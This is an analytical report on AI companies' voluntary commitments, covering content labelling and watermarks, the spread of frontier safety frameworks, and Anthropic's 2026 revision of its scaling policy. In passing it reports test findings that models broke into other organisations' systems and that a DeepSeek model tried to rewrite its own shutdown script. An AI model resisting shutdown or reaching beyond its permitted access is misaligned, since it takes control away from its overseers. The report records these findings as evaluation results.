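### Do companies keep visible promises better?

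If companies keep their promises mainly for reputation, they should do best on the ones outsiders can see. At first sight, the scores fit this prediction. Companies score highest on labels and public reports, which anyone can check, and lowest on protecting model weights, which outsiders can't see.

But a study based on public documents would find this pattern even if companies kept both kinds of promise equally often. Suppose they carried out 60 percent of their visible promises and 60 percent of their hidden ones. If they disclosed all of the visible work but only a third of the hidden work, they would score 60 percent on the visible promises and 20 percent on the hidden ones.

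Comparing practices that are equally visible avoids some of this problem. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, but only five reported the results of adversarial testing. Both would appear in the same kind of public document, but a list of capabilities also helps to sell the model, while a list of successful attacks may put buyers off. Bounties are visible too, since they work only if people know about them, yet half of the companies could not show that they offered one for AI. A company concerned about its reputation seems more likely to keep a promise when doing so makes its product look good than when outsiders can merely see the result.

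A score of zero on weight security may often reflect secrecy rather than neglect. Protecting weights against a determined thief is expensive, and restricting who can use them slows down a company's own researchers, but companies also have commercial reasons to guard them. Publishing the details could help a thief. Still, secrecy can't explain all of the difference between companies' scores, because Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each described enough of their precautions to score 67 percent. Other companies could probably have published something similar without helping anyone break in.

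There is some direct evidence that hidden safeguards were weaker than they should have been. METR found gaps in Anthropic's internal monitoring, and in 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The public could not inspect the systems that failed in these cases, but public safeguards failed too, as GPT-5.6's did in testing. A fair comparison would need the same evaluators to examine both kinds of safeguard at the same company. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators working inside developers could next check the protection of model weights.

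## Do companies label AI-made content beyond what the law asks?

Companies appeared to keep their White House pledge to label AI-made images and audio better than their other pledges, but Wang and colleagues scored it from company documents rather than from what people see. An image can lose its label at several points between the generator and the phone that displays it.

### How a content credential works

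Content credentials are signed data attached to a file that record how it came about, including whether anyone used AI. The technical standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the basic unit as a manifest, a set of signed statements about a file's origin and edits. For an AI-made image, the process has five steps:

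1. The generator writes the statements, for example that a particular model made the image on 5 December.
2. It computes a hash of the image, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the image, and adds it to the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key. An accompanying certificate shows which company owns the key.
4. It stores the signed manifest inside the image file.
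5. A viewer's software computes the hash again, verifies the signature and checks the certificate against a list of trusted ones. If everything matches, it displays the statements.

Editing software that supports the standard can add its own signed record of each change. If someone alters the image with other software, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. But anyone who wants to hide an image's origin can delete the manifest. The file then looks like all the images that never had one, so viewers can't infer anything about an image's origin from a missing manifest.

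A valid credential shows only a file's history, which *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) distinguishes from proof that the content is truthful. For example, a camera can attach a valid credential to a photograph of a staged event.

### A mark in the pixels

A watermark such as Google's SynthID is part of the picture, so it can survive when the attached data are lost. In a simplified version, a generator picks half of an image's million pixels at random, makes them one brightness level lighter on a scale of 256, and makes the rest one level darker, a change nobody would notice. A detector with a record of which pixels were lightened then compares the average brightness of the two groups. In an unmarked image with ordinary contrast, the averages would typically differ by about 0.1 of a level by chance. In the marked image they differ by about 2 levels, far more than chance would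 produce. SynthID's patterns are more elaborate, but it also relies on a detector finding something that people can't see.

A watermark usually holds much less information than a manifest, and only someone with the right detector can read it. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) noted that Meta did not share the model needed to find its invisible watermark. One reason to keep a detector secret is that a forger who had it could keep altering an image until the detector stopped finding the mark. But other platforms can't use a detector that one company keeps to itself. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in Google's efforts to promote trust across platforms.

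In a small test, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, gave Google's chatbot Gemini five images from Google's image generator without their visible watermarks. Gemini identified all five as AI-made. A watermark can also help a platform find a stored copy of an image's manifest after someone has stripped the manifest from the file.

### How one image loses its label

A realistic AI-generated image posted on social media may lack a content credential because the generator never attached one. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a 2026 audit by Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported that Meta did not seem to add content credentials to images from meta.ai. Meta sits on the steering committee of C2PA, the group that develops the standard for these credentials.

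Whether a file has credentials can also depend on how the user saves it. The forum post *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly* describes one user's tests of OpenAI's video generator Sora. The user found credentials only in videos downloaded without the visible watermark, although OpenAI claimed that all of the videos had them. A screenshot of a picture has no credentials at all.

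Nine platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, say they check uploads for signals that AI generators have attached, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026). But platforms often strip attached data to save bandwidth and protect privacy. Even a platform that reads the data before stripping it may show nothing to viewers. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that platforms sometimes use the data only internally.

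If a label appears, it may be easy to miss, or it may show in a platform's app but not on its website. If another user downloads the picture and posts it elsewhere, the second platform may have no credential to read.

A labeling system can be unreliable even when each step is fairly reliable. If a label survives each of four steps 80 percent of the time, viewers see it on 41 percent of images. Making the generator's step perfect would raise that only to 51 percent. If the platform never displays labels, viewers won't see them even if the generator's step is perfect.

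### What the law requires in December 2026

*Assembly Bill No. 853* (California Legislature, 2025) postponed the start of California's AI Transparency Act from 1 January to 2 August 2026. The marking duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act began on the same day and now cover older systems too (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

| From | Law | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
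| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act | Providers of new generative AI systems | Put a machine-readable mark in images, video, audio and text |
| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act | Those who use AI professionally to make deepfakes or publish text on matters of public interest | Disclose the use of AI visibly |
| 2 August 2026 | California | Providers of generative AI systems | Put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio; offer a free checking tool |
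| 2 December 2026 | EU AI Act | Providers of systems on the market before August | Meet the same marking duty as new systems |
| 1 January 2027 | California | Large online platforms | Detect and show origin data; do not knowingly strip it |
| 1 January 2028 | California | Makers of new cameras and other recording devices | Offer hidden disclosures and switch them on by default |

These laws put most of the burden on the companies that provide AI generators. In the EU, the Digital Services Act lists prominent labels among the ways a large platform can reduce risks from deepfakes, but does not directly oblige platforms to use them. Individuals who make deepfakes for purely personal purposes don't have to disclose them. In California, platforms can still legally strip credentials until the end of December. The rule that will then forbid this applies only where avoiding the loss is technically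 feasible, according to the final wording reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026).

In June, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out how companies can meet the new duties. By 18 November it had 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI (European Commission, 2026). Signing is not over-compliance, for the same reason that signing the EU's code for general-purpose models is not. Signatories also benefit in practice, because the European Commission promises in *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) that enforcement against them will focus on whether they follow the code.

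Until 30 September, California required large providers to offer users the option of a visible label. An amendment that took effect that day removed this requirement but kept the one for a hidden disclosure and extended it to providers with fewer than a million users (Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026)). A developer that still offers Californians a visible label therefore now exceeds what state law requires.

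Companies can also exceed the EU rules by marking content that was already in circulation before August. The Commission recommends this where feasible, but COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that it isn't mandatory. A developer could also let independent testers measure how well its marks survive editing. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), Article 50 doesn't require an independent audit or a common test, and the developer can control the only tool that detects its mark.

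### Who labelled before they had to

According to *AI Watermarking* (2026), Adobe began working on provenance in 2019, long before these duties. In October 2023, Leica released the first consumer camera with built-in content credentials, more than four years before California will require them. Both companies have customers who may want to prove that their pictures are genuine, so a commercial motive is as plausible as a reputational one.

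The big AI developers had less choice about labelling than their announcements suggested. Meta's February 2024 promise to help people recognise realistic AI images went beyond the law, but not beyond the White House pledge to develop labels that it had already signed. Developers also had their own reason to mark images. AI models can deteriorate if trained on AI-made content, and marks make that content easier to filter out.

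The practice had not spread far beyond this small group. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators and found that 19 (38 percent) had adequate machine-readable marking and only four (8 percent) had adequate visible labels for deepfakes. They published these results in March 2025, more than a year before the law required either measure, so the results reflect voluntary practice rather than compliance.

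The gap between the two figures fits the incentives described. Providers often want to let customers make pictures without any sign of AI, and a visible label spoils the picture for many buyers. An invisible mark bothers customers less, and the company can still tell regulators and journalists about it.

Text is a better test of whether companies would label without any requirement, because the White House pledge apparently did not cover it. Google extended SynthID to text, but OpenAI built a text watermark and withheld it, according to *Watermarks Without Verification*. Uuk (2026) reported in *The Watermarking Era* that in August 2026, just as the EU duty took effect, Anthropic set out how it would mark Claude's text. A company that marks its text when competitors don't risks losing customers who want to pass the text off as their own, such as students. A law that covers every provider reduces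 that risk.

### What happened when testers uploaded AI content

In 2025, The Washington Post uploaded AI-made content to eight major platforms to check what labels viewers would see. Only YouTube added a warning, and it was hidden in the video's description, according to the newspaper's account in the AI Incident Database.

In a larger test that autumn, Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 percent. Pinterest did best, with 55 percent. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

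In its 2026 audit, Indicator tested platforms' labelling with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved. Google had become more consistent about attaching credentials. These tests do not separate the generator's failures from the platform's, so a low score does not show which company was at fault.

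Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, came closer to isolating the platforms' role in labelling. They uploaded content from ten generators, carrying standard AI signals, to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 61 percent of these uploads. They also commonly stripped the signals afterwards.

The same researchers collected 10,722 posts by searching for AI and for subjects that pose risks to society, and had experts examine 500 of them. The posts that the experts judged to be deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views, and platforms had labeled only 33 percent of them. This share is lower than the 61 percent probably because people can choose tools that leave no mark, or remove the mark before posting. The experts' definition also included convincing fakes made without AI, which no AI generator could have marked.

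Platforms now apply more of the labels themselves. In August 2025, the research group AI Forensics found that TikTok had labelled about 1 percent of posts from accounts that used AI agents to produce content, while the accounts' owners had labelled 30 percent. The samples differ too much to measure the increase in platform labels precisely.

None of these upload tests measured how often platforms put an AI label on a genuine photograph, so a platform could raise its score by labelling almost everything. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found that only Pinterest and Vimeo let people appeal if their work was wrongly labelled.

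### Do labels change what viewers believe?

Research on how viewers respond to labels is mixed. In a review of earlier studies, Rijsbosch and colleagues report that labels can help people recognise AI-made content and can help counter misinformation, and that users generally want them. But labels don't cancel the harmful effects of such content, and many people are unsure what they mean. Someone may take "made with AI" to mean "false", and some studies found that labels reduced belief in true claims that came with AI-made pictures.

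Some studies also found that labelling some posts made people more likely to believe misleading AI content that had no label. This effect can outweigh the benefit of labels when platforms miss most deepfakes. Suppose 100 deepfakes reach equal audiences and platforms label 33. If viewers are 30 percentage points less likely to believe a labelled fake but 10 points more likely to believe each of the other 67, labelling still reduces false belief overall. If they are 15 points more likely to believe the unlabelled fakes, the harm slightly outweighs the benefit. Labelling a larger share of deepfakes therefore warns more viewers and leaves fewer fakes that gain credibility from having no label.

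Some studies found that people engage less with posts labelled as AI-made, which may discourage creators from disclosing their use of AI. Platforms that earn money from attention could also lose some revenue by labelling thoroughly.

### Why so many companies joined

Joining C2PA or signing a labelling code is easy compared with making labels work, and everyone can see who has joined. In the signalling model, such an easy step does little to distinguish careful companies from careless ones. Labels also help viewers only if the companies that make image generators attach credentials and platforms keep and display them, so each side can plausibly blame the other when labels don't appear.

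That excuse is weakest for Google and Meta, which own both generators and platforms. When they failed to label images from their own tools, they could have fixed the problem without a rival's cooperation. For Meta, the missing credentials and Instagram's score suggest symbolic compliance, though the company has also made some real effort by adding visible and invisible watermarks to its images. Technical trouble could explain part of the failure, but Brendan Quinn, who heads a standards body for the news industry, told Indicator that platforms already have the talent and "simply need the will to prioritize it."

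Much of the recent activity is preparation for the law. OpenAI announced on 19 May 2026 that it would expand its use of content credentials and SynthID and release a public checking tool, according to AI Productivity. The EU and California duties began less than eleven weeks later. Meta signed the EU labelling code only days before the deadline, although it had refused to sign the EU's code for general-purpose models a year earlier, according to PPC Land. *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* (Mantzarlis, 2025) describes a "grand bargain" in which regulators leave developers fairly free to build general-purpose tools as long as they invest in transparency. Under that bargain, labels help companies avoid stricter rules on what their tools may produce.

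Companies' voluntary work still made the laws easier to write. California requires hidden disclosures to work with widely recognised industry standards, and companies had spent years developing one. California's act then influenced Europe. In a statement published in the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs of the working group behind the EU code's marking rules credited the act with an "instrumental role."

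California's platform rule will help show whether platforms could have done better earlier. If someone repeats the upload tests soon after 1 January 2027 and Instagram labels most AI images, its earlier results were more likely due to a lack of will than to technical obstacles. If its score barely improves despite possible penalties of $5,000 per violation per day, the technical obstacles may be real, or the platform may not expect the state to enforce the rule.

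## Did safety frameworks spread from one company to the industry?

Unlike content credentials, which companies developed together through an industry group, frontier safety frameworks began with a single company, Anthropic. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and by the end of 2025 eleven other companies had published frameworks. Anthropic had hoped other companies would do this and takes some of the credit. How much it deserves depends on why they followed and which parts of the original policy they kept.

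### How an if-then commitment works

Anthropic wanted rules for dangers that did not exist yet but could emerge quickly. Anthropic (2026) recounts that it therefore chose conditional, or "if-then," commitments. Rather than adopt expensive safeguards at once, it promised to adopt them if its models became capable enough to need them. For the most destructive weapons, the rule in the 2025 version worked like this:

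1. Anthropic sets a danger threshold. A model crosses it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. Staff test new models to find out how close they are to the threshold.
3. If a model reaches it, the company must apply a stricter set of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3. These include filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.
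4. If the safeguards aren't ready, Anthropic pauses development and release until they are.

Anthropic switched on the Level 3 safeguards in May 2025. It has been hard to determine whether a model meets the condition that requires them. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic says it has applied the safeguards anyway in such cases. Economists would expect this margin for error when tests are unreliable.

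A conditional promise is cheap to make early. If managers see a 5 percent chance of needing a $100 million safeguard in the next two years, the promise has an expected cost of $5 million. Once the chance is 80 percent, the expected cost is $80 million. This helps explain why many companies could adopt such promises quickly, and why some later reconsidered them.

### The hope of a race to the top

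Anthropic hoped its policy would start a "race to the top," in which other developers would introduce similar policies, rather than a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts its safeguards because its rivals do. It hoped these policies would become a voluntary industry standard or inform new laws.

The spread of safety frameworks is a race only if some developer goes further after its rivals catch up. Suppose a developer publishes a stronger practice, and its rivals match it because customers, recruits or officials ask why they haven't. If everyone then stops, the industry has improved only once. Counting frameworks can show that companies caught up, but showing a race requires comparing what the frameworks contain.

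OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic counts both as successes of its own policy, which it says "did encourage other AI companies to adopt somewhat similar standards." Anthropic is judging its own influence, though, and the order of events doesn't prove its claim. OpenAI and Google had signed the White House pledge two months before Anthropic's policy came out, so they were already under pressure to show how they handled dangerous models.

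The idea of a safety framework may not have started at Anthropic. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR introduced the concept in 2023, before any company tried it. METR is describing its own influence, but if it is right, some companies that seem to have copied Anthropic may instead have followed the same advice from METR.

### What governments added at Seoul

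Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and four more joined later. Their frameworks had to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and explain how the companies would keep risks below them. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

The February 2025 deadline led more companies to publish safety frameworks. METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Five more companies published frameworks around the time of the Paris summit. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with frameworks, the original three plus Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI.

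All nine of the later companies had signed the Seoul pledge. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not, and neither had published a framework by then. This suggests that more companies published frameworks because they had promised governments they would than because Anthropic had published one. This evidence isn't conclusive, because companies that already meant to publish a framework had less reason to refuse to sign. The same selection problem complicates the studies of Responsible Care.

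Signing also did not ensure that a company published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signers that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR did not count either as a framework for severe risks. Ten months after the deadline, eight of the twenty signers had not published such a framework, which was the main thing they had promised.

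xAI was late in a different way. It had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and published the final version in August 2025, with weaker promises about outside testing.

Political pressure therefore explains fairly well which companies published and when, but not as well why they all published the same kind of document. The Seoul pledge included thresholds, matching safeguards and a readiness to stop, which is more or less what Anthropic had published eight months earlier. Wildeford describes this as a common path, in which one company's policy becomes a pledge between industry and government, then accepted practice, and finally law. He compares it to early aviation, where airlines' voluntary standards later became the basis for federal regulation.

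### Who copied from whom

The wording of the frameworks is better evidence of borrowing than their dates. A model crosses one of OpenAI's thresholds if it gives "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, enough help to create known biological or chemical threats. Microsoft's threshold refers to help for a medium-skilled person, such as someone with a science or engineering education. Both are close to Anthropic's threshold. Microsoft also grades risks as low, medium, high or critical, the scale in OpenAI's first framework, so it probably borrowed from OpenAI too.

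Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Their work makes them well placed to know, but they don't trace particular clauses back to Anthropic's framework.

Companies could also draw on outside help when writing their frameworks. METR has written two example frameworks, one of them for companies that are not yet at the frontier, and METR's *Published company policies* repeats its offer to help developers write their own. The Frontier Model Forum has published an issue brief listing the components a framework should have. SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, helped write G42's framework. It is therefore hard to credit Anthropic with every similarity, since two companies that never read each other's frameworks could have got the same clause from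 a shared source.

There is little evidence that frameworks spread through people changing jobs. Several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so the two companies' safety researchers knew each other, and the founders must have brought ideas with them. Showing that this shaped a framework would require drafts or testimony linking a particular clause to someone who had changed companies.

Most recently, safety frameworks have spread through law. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The legal texts use ideas that companies already had. For example, the EU's Code of Practice requires signers to define at least one level of risk that their model has not yet reached, so they have to plan for a more dangerous model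 than the one they have. From now on, a new framework is poor evidence that a developer is imitating Anthropic, because large developers in California have to publish one.

### Which parts spread

METR compared the twelve frameworks for nine common elements. It recorded only whether each element was present, not how demanding it was.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
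| Some form of oversight | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| A timetable for testing | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

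The six frameworks with all nine elements are those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Cohere's has four. The elements every company adopted are the least specific. Three companies left out capability thresholds, so they did not copy the central idea of Anthropic's policy, which is that reaching a certain capability triggers safeguards. They may have met the Seoul pledge with some other kind of threshold.

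The companies also changed which dangers their frameworks covered. The frameworks most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Meta covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code. It leaves out AI systems that act on their own because it considers research on this danger too immature. Cohere's customers may well care more about the dangers it covers than about those Anthropic covers.

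*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored how demanding the twelve frameworks' clauses are, on a scale of 0 to 100 percent, against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 and G42 at 24. Cohere scored lowest at 8, and the median was 18. G42's third place deserves some caution because most of the researchers work at SaferAI, which helped to write G42's framework.

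Low scores against such a demanding standard are not very informative on their own. The "peer ceiling" is more useful. It is the score a company would get if it used the best clause any of the twelve had written on each criterion. Suppose one company scores 60 percent on thresholds and zero on oversight, while another does the reverse. Each averages 30 percent, but a company that copied the better half of each framework would score 60 percent. For the twelve actual frameworks, the peer ceiling was 54 percent, three times the median score.

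If companies were racing to the top, they should have adopted each other's best clauses, and the gap between the ceiling and the median should be small. The gap is largest for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where the ceiling is 75 percent and the median is 20 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have not adopted practices that already exist, since banks and nuclear operators have used risk committees and internal auditors for decades. Risk analysis has a ceiling of only 39 percent, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out how to do it well for AI.

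The governance scores also show what companies preferred not to copy. Ten of the twelve frameworks describe reasonably well how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model. Far fewer give anyone the standing to challenge that decision:

- Only Anthropic's describes in detail a senior officer responsible for managing these risks.
- Only G42's sets up a formal management committee for them.
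- Seven scored zero on internal audit.
- None promised outside evaluators that they could publish their findings without interference, although Anthropic has since given METR's embedded team much of that freedom.

All of these clauses would appear in the same public document, so visibility can't explain why only some spread. A list of dangers leaves managers free to decide, whereas an independent auditor or risk officer can constrain their decisions. That seems to explain the difference better than technical difficulty does. Some companies may have such people without mentioning them in a framework, and a company can also write a strong rule and never follow it.

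On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Stelling and colleagues offer two readings: the leaders could learn from smaller companies, or smaller companies can make ambitious promises because they are less likely to have to carry them out. The second reading better fits how if-then commitments work, since a company whose models are far from any danger threshold can promise almost anything without having to act on it soon.

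### The companies that held out

Mistral, the leading European developer, signed the Seoul pledge but had still published no framework when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, and it came last in the institute's ranking. A developer can have an unpublished framework, because companies that sign the EU's code send theirs to the AI Office. Still, Mistral's leaders don't seem embarrassed. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the American debate over AI safety a cover for rivals' "negligence." A company that tells customers the danger comes from its competitors' carelessness gains less from a reputation for caution.

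Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, and Alibaba had no published framework in June either. Few Chinese developers publish test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only 31 had a published safety result of their own, nine of them by launch. The companies may have tested more models privately, and the count, which goes back to 2021, includes many that no framework would have covered.

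DeepSeek stopped being a holdout on 3 December 2026, when it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks. It distributes many of its models as open weights, which anyone can download and run without the company's filters. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, a Chinese news report, describes three levels:

- At L1, a model poses less risk than the strongest open-weight model already available, and DeepSeek can release its weights.
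- At L2, it matches or exceeds that model but falls short of the frontier. DeepSeek must test it without filters, apply strict safeguards and get approval from an internal ethics committee.
- At L3, it matches or exceeds the frontier. DeepSeek will not release the weights unless its analysis documents a safety margin.

DeepSeek's framework has the same if-then form as Anthropic's policy, but its thresholds depend on what rivals release. An L3 model would drop to L1 if another company released the weights of a more dangerous one. One argument for this is that withholding a model protects few people if anyone can download a more dangerous one. But if every developer reasons this way, the standard drifts toward that of the least careful developer. DeepSeek was not the first to do this, since Google DeepMind and Meta also judge some risks by what other models already make possible.

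DeepSeek's policy shows unusually clear borrowing, from a Chinese framework rather than Anthropic's. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the policy refers to categories of unacceptable risk from a template framework by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. DeepSeek had also commissioned Concordia to test one of its models. About a week before the policy appeared, Concordia reported that the model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the provider's filters, and in 12 percent with them. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul pledge, so the Chinese template and the awkward test result may have prompted its policy, as the summit did for other companies.

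### Why success removes the reward

A company that publishes a safety framework for its reputation gains most when no other company has one, and each company that joins reduces the others' incentive to do the work properly. Suppose outsiders can't tell a good framework from a bad one and divide 12 units of goodwill equally among the companies that have one. If a serious framework costs the equivalent of 3 units, the first company gets all 12 and comes out well ahead. With four companies, each gets 3 and breaks even. With twelve, each gets 1, which is less than a serious framework costs but more than the half unit a thin one costs.

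As more companies adopt frameworks, those without one also face a penalty. Nobody criticised developers for lacking a framework in August 2023, but by 2026 the lack of one counted against Mistral in a public ranking. The penalty keeps companies from withdrawing their frameworks, but a weak framework is enough to avoid it. This would produce roughly what Stelling and colleagues found, a dozen documents with similar headings and a low median score.

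Published scores could restore some of the reputational reward for good frameworks by helping outsiders tell them from weak ones. Stelling and colleagues hope that public assessment will push companies to improve. The effect depends on whether customers, recruits or officials read the scores. The best framework scored only 34 percent, so even the top-ranked company has little to advertise.

To stay distinctive, a leader has to offer something its rivals lack. In February 2026, in the same revision that dropped its pause commitment, Anthropic promised to publish Risk Reports every three to six months, with an overall assessment of the danger from its models and its reasons for going ahead. Williams and Freund noted that no other frontier developer explained such decisions in a structured way. California and the EU expect companies to give regulators broadly similar information, so the main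 difference is that the public can read it.

In the revision, Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better than its own and the cost is comparable. This promise fits a race to the top unusually well. Williams and Freund would like other developers to adopt it and the Risk Reports, but they worry that rivals will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

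## Why do companies weaken commitments they made freely?

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew the central promise of its safety policy, about two and a half years after making it. No law had forced the company to make the promise or to withdraw it. Anthropic published its reasons, and critics had kept records of what its staff used to say. Both can be partly checked against the company's behaviour over the following nine months.

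### What Anthropic dropped, kept and added

Anthropic's pause commitment, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), was a public promise not to train or release any model that could cause a catastrophe until the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations are much more demanding, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

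| Subject | Before 24 February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training and release | No general duty to pause |
| Protecting model weights from state-backed thieves | Anthropic's own duty at higher danger levels | Recommendation for the industry |
| Existing safeguards against biological and chemical weapons | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Plans for future safeguards | Higher safety levels, mostly undefined | Public roadmap of goals, not binding |
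| Explaining decisions to the public | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Report every three to six months |
| A rival's better safeguard | No commitment | Significant effort to match it at similar cost |

Anthropic also kept a senior officer responsible for the policy, a channel for staff to report breaches, and a yearly outside review of whether it follows its procedures. It added a check on arguments that its models are acceptable because rivals' models are already dangerous. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the company's directors, must both approve the Risk Report.

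Williams and Freund noticed that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, along with a reference to cyber operations, which it had been assessing without making them a formal category. Anthropic gave no explanation. Six weeks later it held back Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, a danger the policy no longer mentioned. This was the most expensive precaution Anthropic had taken with a model up to then.

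### Smaller changes came first

Anthropic had loosened the policy before. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold safety buffer the policy required. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer. In May 2025, the month it first switched on its stricter Level 3 safeguards, Anthropic no longer required those safeguards to stop theft by employees with sophisticated skills.

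Anthropic had a plausible reason each time it weakened a commitment. Frequent deadlines had pushed staff to run tests rather than improve them, and few employees were in a position to steal a model. A company that writes the first policy of its kind should also expect to get some details wrong.

If Anthropic were only correcting mistakes, we would expect it to tighten rules about as often as it loosened them. It did tighten some, adding a danger threshold in 2024 for AI that speeds up AI research and another in 2025 for models that help state weapons programmes. But most of the additions concern what Anthropic must examine, explain or publish, while the most important reductions concern requirements that could have delayed a model. We would expect this pattern if Anthropic were more willing to accept scrutiny than delay.

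### The company's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the 2026 rewrite. The first was that its danger thresholds were ambiguous, as its biology tests had already shown. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade other developers and governments to act. It supported a long laboratory trial to learn more about biological risks, but by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

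The second reason is political. Anthropic had expected governments to help with the most demanding safeguards by the time those safeguards became necessary, but American policy shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

Finally, Anthropic argued that no company could meet the highest standards alone. It cited RAND, a research organisation that ranks model weight security on five levels. RAND judges that Level 5, which should stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

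The RAND quotation isn't enough to support Anthropic's case. The standard that Anthropic moved from its own duties to its industry recommendations was roughly Level 4, which may have been achievable even if Level 5 was impossible. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic thought meeting some of its commitments on its own would cost too much. That doesn't mean it was impossible, and outsiders can't check the claim without knowing how much Anthropic would have had to spend or how long it would have had to wait.

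A collective action problem underlies all three reasons. If Anthropic paused and its rivals carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It could have waited, or defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them. It rejected the loose definition as contrary to the spirit of the policy, although such symbolic compliance would probably have drawn much less criticism.

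### The pressure not to find a danger

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also objected to the incentives the old policy created. As Williams and Freund summarise his argument, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

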